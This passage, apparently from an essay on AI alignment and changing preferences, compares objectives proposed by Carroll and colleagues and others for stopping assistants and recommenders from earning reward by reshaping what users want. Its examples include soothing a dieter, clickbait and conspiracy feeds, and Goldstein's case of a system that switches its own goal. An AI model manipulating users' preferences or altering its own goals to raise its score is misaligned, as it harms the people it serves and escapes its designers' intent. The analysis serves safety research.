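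Another version of the rule, which philosophers call necessitarianism, counts only the wants a person will have whichever option is chosen. *Acquired Tastes and Necessary Interests* (2019), a blog post, motivates it with a case from Jeff McMahan. A patient can have five more happy years, or take a cure that greatly extends his life but leaves him with completely different memories, values and personality. If he takes the cure, the person he becomes will have a strong interest in those extra years. McMahan's account is meant to justify refusing the cure, and the post argues that his supporters should ignore interests that will exist only if the patient accepts it.

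For Alice, this rule removes both possible Wednesday preferences, because she regrets the burger only if the assistant leaves her alone and is glad of it only if the assistant soothes her. The remaining sum is 6 − 8 = −2, and the burger scores 1 with or without the soothing, so changing Alice earns nothing, as the designer wanted. But an assistant that couldn't soothe her would order salad, because her regret would come whatever it did and would therefore count. If engineers then give it the ability to soothe her, her regret stops counting and it orders the burger, even if it never uses that ability.

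Ben Bradley objects to necessitarianism with another food example. Mikey has no interest in trying a certain dish, but Jane persuades him to, and he likes it. He wants the dish only because he tried it, so necessitarianism implies that trying it did him no good. That seems wrong, since many people first tried a favourite food because somebody pressed them to.

The blog post first replies that pleasure is good for Mikey whether or not he wants it, which means giving up the preference-satisfaction account. Its second reply is that Mikey already wanted pleasure, so the dish satisfied a want he would have had anyway. This keeps the account but restores much of the credit the rule removed. Alice presumably wanted peace of mind before the assistant said anything, and if that want counts, soothing her earns credit after all. Very general wants, such as wanting pleasure or a meaningful life, could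 justify almost any change that people end up enjoying.

### Whether one satisfied want can replace another

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends rules of this kind with a case adapted from Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. He can take a pill that would make him abandon them all and want only to read about science. He is already happy, but the pill would increase his lifetime satisfaction. If welfare is a sum of satisfied wants, the pill is better for him even if he hates the idea. John Rawls objected that such views turn people into "bare persons", who would give up any loyalty for more satisfaction. The essay argues that if the man would rather keep his attachments, the pill could be worse for him.

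Yu's appeal to hidden desires, which helped with the pilot and her pill, doesn't help here, because we can stipulate that the gain is larger however strongly the man wants to keep his attachments. A defender of the sum might say that he is neglecting his future satisfaction, like someone who won't save for retirement. The essay answers that the retired person will exist and have needs whatever he does now. The man's desire to read about science will exist only if he takes the pill, so by refusing it he neglects nothing he will ever want. I find this distinction convincing, and it explains why necessitarianism is attractive despite Mikey.

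If we instead say that the two lives are too different to compare, we would have no reason to stop someone from slipping the man the pill, as the essay points out.

One compromise is to give created wants less weight than others, so that only a large gain can justify creating them. In the draft *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, Goldstein examines a version that Pettigrew proposed in his book. Goldstein writes about an AI system that can change its own goal, but the arithmetic also applies to a system that can change a person. The system values paperclips at 1 each and has made 500. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more, for a total of 1,000 by both its present and future values. If it switches to valuing staples at 10 each, it will make 500 staples, an outcome worth 500 by its present values and 5,000 by its new ones. The average is 2,750, which is more than 1,000, so the system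 switches.

Giving psychologically distant selves less weight, as Pettigrew does, can prevent this. In Goldstein's example, the switch is no longer worthwhile if the new values have a weight below 1/9. For Alice, the weight on her induced gladness would have to be below 1/4 to make soothing her not worthwhile. But if the assistant could make her glad by 20 instead of 4, the weight would have to be below 1/20. Goldstein asks whether the weights could make a system exactly indifferent to every such change, which would require the designer to know how much each possible change is worth. Weights that fall with distance would also penalise large changes for the better, such as recovery from an addiction.

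### Scoring by the preferences she would have had

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. One of them, which they call natural shifts reward, applies the replacement repair to every step. The system maximises the expected value of:

> Σₜ Σ_θ P(θ at step t | inaction) · R_θ(step t)

Here θ is a cognitive state and R_θ is the person's reward function in that state. Each step gets the score the person would have given it at that time if the system had done nothing. When her state is uncertain, the formula averages over the possible states, as in the estimate from other dieters. Only the preferences of the moment count, so Tuesday's dinner is scored by what she craves on Tuesday, and the burger scores 8 higher than the alternative. A designer who wanted all three days to count would have to add her preferences from the other two.

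This objective is better than the initial objective at letting people's preferences change. Suppose Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist but would recover if the system left him alone. The system shows him one more conspiracy theory, because he still wants it at the first step. Then it stops, because the recovered Bob judges every later step.

The formula may score a result by preferences that the person living with it does not have. In the clickbait example with ten headlines, the reader would have stayed trusting if the system had shown her ordinary news. The formula therefore scores all ten headlines by a trusting reader's preferences, and clickbait earns 10 × 8 = 80. But every headline after the first is worth only 1 to her, so she gets 8 + 9 × 1 = 17, when honest headlines would have given her 10 × 5 = 50. Derek is no better off than before. He would keep his ambition to be a poet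 if the assistant did nothing, so the formula scores his life by the preferences of an ambitious Derek, even though the actual Derek hates that life.

In both cases the system changes someone without earning any reward for the change. Earlier researchers generally assumed that such side effects would do less harm than influence a system is rewarded for. Farquhar and colleagues formalised that assumption in 2022 under the name "stability", but Carroll and colleagues report that it didn't hold in their own simulated recommender.

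Another of the eight objectives forbids the side effects as well. The system maximises ordinary real-time reward, but it may use only policies that satisfy:

> P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

Every possible sequence of Alice's cognitive states must be exactly as likely as if the system had done nothing. This rules out the earlier examples of soothing, clickbait and Derek's career as a poet. The assistant may still order Alice the burger, as long as the meal itself doesn't change her.

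But the condition also rules out much ordinary help. A recipe suggestion that raised the chance of Alice coming to like lentils from 20% to 21% would violate it. Cognitive states can include beliefs, so the assistant might not be allowed to tell her that the rumour about the salads was false. In all five examples that Carroll and colleagues list, the best policy under this objective is to do nothing, if showing ordinary news counts as doing nothing. A designer could relax the condition to allow small differences in probability, but she would need a way to measure them, and the system would tend to use the full allowed difference on whichever change raised its reward the most.

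### Choosing one judge

A simpler way to stop a system from gaining by changing the judge is to fix the judge in advance. Under what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward, the system maximises:

> Σₜ R_c(step t)

where c is a single cognitive state that the designer has chosen. Harsanyi's informed preferences could fill this role. Another candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal from 2004 to use what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Soothing Alice then has no effect on how the assistant's score values each meal, because c stays the same whatever happens to her.

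Choosing c is difficult. Nobody can collect data from a fully informed person, and if the designer sets c to the state Derek is in when he still dreams of poetry, the assistant makes him a poet, just as it did under the initial objective.

The designer can't make the choice from the numbers alone either. Bob's are identical to Diana's, so no general formula could favour the original Bob in his case and the energised Diana in hers. In principle, the designer could elicit more information from both of them until their numbers differed. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for every relevant consideration, especially in a system such as a social media feed, which influences its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

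### A policy that no self thinks worse than inaction

The last of the eight objectives avoids choosing a judge by consulting all of them. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every cognitive state θ the person could reach:

> total reward from the policy, by R_θ ≥ total reward from inaction, by R_θ

Among the policies that pass, the system picks a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Each self compares the policy with inaction on her own scale, so the selves don't need a common unit, and an arbitrary zero point can't create an incentive to change anyone.

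The system may influence a person if their present self and all their possible future selves accept it. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided would be worse than either career. The system may therefore encourage either one.

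Few cases are like Taylor's. The original Bob's objection is enough to rule out conspiracy theories, but tired Diana's objection also stops the system from encouraging her to exercise, even though she would be glad of it afterwards. The more a person's possible selves disagree, the more likely the only policy left is to do nothing.

Selves that never come to exist also have a veto. Suppose the system could show Bob fact-checks, which the original Bob values at 20 and the conspiracy theorist at −200. Doing nothing is worth 10 to the original Bob and −100 to the conspiracy theorist. The original Bob prefers the fact-checks, but the system can't show them because the conspiracy theorist, who would exist only if the system created him, prefers inaction. Necessitarianism instead gives the conspiracy theorist's preferences no weight. I think it handles this case better, although under the same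 rule Alice's regret didn't count.

### What counts as doing nothing

How cautious the rule is depends on its baseline, which is what would happen if the assistant did nothing. On the earlier scale, Alice rates going without dinner 0 every day and rates both meals higher. If inaction means that she goes without dinner, both salad and the burger pass, and the rule doesn't choose between them. It even permits the burger followed by soothing, unless one of her selves dislikes the soothing so much that she would rather go hungry. If Alice would have ordered a burger for herself without the assistant, salad fails because it is worse than inaction for her Tuesday self. If she would have prepared a salad on Monday and eaten it on Tuesday, the burger fails because it is worse than inaction for her Monday self.

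Researchers who study how recommendation algorithms amplify certain posts on social media have the same difficulty. They have judged an algorithm's effects by comparing it with a feed that shows the newest posts first, with random recommendations, with other recommenders and with having no platform at all. A user's preferences might develop differently under each of these, so the algorithm could count as influencing her on one comparison and not on another. Carroll and colleagues still think the idea of inaction is useful for analysis, and that designers have more reason to be careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

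The comparison gets harder over time. It is fairly easy to imagine how Alice would have felt on Wednesday without the soothing. But after five years of using the assistant, she may have different friends, habits and opinions from those she would have had without it. A randomised trial could show how the assistant changes people on average, but not who Alice would have been.

The natural course of a person's preferences isn't necessarily good for her either. Without the assistant, Alice might have spent the evening looking at advertisements for burgers. Rules that protect that course also protect the advertisements' effect on what she wants.

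### Judging how the change came about

None of these formulas accounts for how a person's preferences changed, such as whether she learned something true or someone wore her down. Philosophers and economists who study nudges have tried to judge influence more directly. A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option without removing any others, such as listing healthy dishes first on a menu.

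Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, examines a test from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term "nudge". They hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person, given all the evidence, unlimited ability to reason and none of her usual biases, would judge afterwards that it made her better off. She would also have to be glad that she was nudged, not just glad of what she chose, since some people would rather make their own mistakes.

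Even this test requires a theory of rationality, to determine which attitudes are biases. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension and objects to a nudge that would raise it to £200, because he cares much less about his retired self than about himself now. He may approve of the nudge if that attitude is a bias and the test removes it, but he may not if the attitude is reasonable and stays.

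L. A. Paul and Sunstein noticed a more serious problem. Suppose a government nudges a man to adopt a child when he would prefer to remain childless. Once he has bonded with the child, he is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. Pettigrew thinks it should fail, because the government knew that the nudge would change the values by which he would later judge it. The test has the same weakness as the final objective, which let Bob the conspiracy theorist approve of his own conversion.

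Asking the man before the nudge as well as afterwards would block this case, but Pettigrew argues that this amendment still fails. Pettigrew's own test, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, also requires approval at both times, but each time the person judges by a utility function that gives some weight to her values at other times.

Suppose the man now values childless life at 8 and parenthood at 5. If he adopts, he will come to value parenthood at 12; if he doesn't, his values will stay the same. If his present and future values get equal weight, parenthood averages (5 + 12)/2 = 8.5 and childless life averages 8, so he would approve of the nudge in advance. If his present values have a weight above 4/7, or about 57%, he would not. But if the government could make him value parenthood at 20, he would approve in advance even if his present values had a weight of 75%. Whether an influence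 passes this test can therefore depend on how powerful it is, which should not be true of a test for legitimate influence.

Kanwal and Tran argue that alignment should focus mainly on how preferences change. They want designers to govern how AI systems influence preferences as they develop, so that people's values stay coherent and well informed, and people endorse them on reflection. They say this influence should also leave people with more power over an uncertain future and stay within limits that prevent manipulation. The paper supports this with arguments that draw on research in psychology and economics, and with a framework from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time.

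These conditions can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, although their numbers are identical. If the conspiracy theories are false, Bob's new preferences don't rest on good information, whereas Diana may be finding out how exercise makes her feel. Alice's case is harder. Soothing her makes her preferences more coherent by ending the conflict between her diet and her dinners, and whether she endorses the change depends on when someone asks her. If the assistant told her nothing false, a designer would have to decide how much her new peace of mind counts against what she wanted on Monday. An assistant that needs her endorsement also has a reason to influence it, just as it had a reason to influence her regret.

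### Teaching and therapy

Some institutions exist partly to change what people want. Kanwal and Tran mention schools, which try to develop fairness and self-control, and public health programmes, which try to reduce the desire to smoke. Rules against rewarding influence should make it possible to distinguish these from the soothing.

A pupil might want a good mark in chemistry but find the subject dull. She will stay bored if left alone, but an AI tutor could get her to love it. A depressed man might want to feel better and also to avoid other people. He won't recover on his own, but a therapy chatbot could help him want company again.

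| Rule | The tutor | The therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Count only wants they would have anyway | Earns credit for the mark, but none for her new interest | Earns credit for his relief, but none for the friendships he comes to want |
| Antifrustrationism | Gains by preventing a bad mark, or by making her stop caring about marks | Gains by ending his misery, or by lowering his hopes |
| Natural preferences | A pupil who is still bored judges the lessons | A man who still avoids people judges the treatment |
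| No change from the natural course | May not interest her in chemistry | May not help him recover |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the judge, perhaps her school | Depends on the judge, perhaps a clinician |
| No self worse off | May teach her if she prefers it to having no tutor, both bored and interested | May treat him if he prefers it to no treatment, both ill and well |
| Approval before and after | May teach her if she approves at both times, allowing for her other values | May treat him if he approves at both times, allowing for his other values |
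| Conditions on the process | May interest her through good teaching that she can endorse | May treat him honestly, with his considered agreement |

Rules that can take account of what the person wanted beforehand allow the most useful change. A man who goes to therapy often wants to change his desires, and he has this wish whether or not the treatment succeeds. If the target includes that wish, the chatbot can be rewarded for helping him without being rewarded for the new desires themselves.

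Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model represents such wishes only indirectly, when a person's reward function favours a policy that changes her. They suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one cognitive state to another. On Monday, Alice could then give a high value to losing her taste for burgers and a low value to losing her concern for her health.

If the assistant merely adds the wish not to be changed to the person's other preferences, a large enough change can still outweigh it. Under the plain three-day sum, soothing Alice raises the assistant's score from 1.5 to 3. If she also wished, with strength 1, not to be soothed, leaving her alone would score 2.5 and soothing her 2, so the assistant would leave her alone. But if it could make her glad of the burger with strength 20, soothing her would score 10. To protect her, the designer would have to treat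 the wish as a limit on what the assistant may do, whatever the score.

That works for people who can say in advance how they want to change. A six-year-old starting school hasn't done so, and a patient who doesn't believe he is ill may refuse to, so someone else has to decide which changes a system may make to them.
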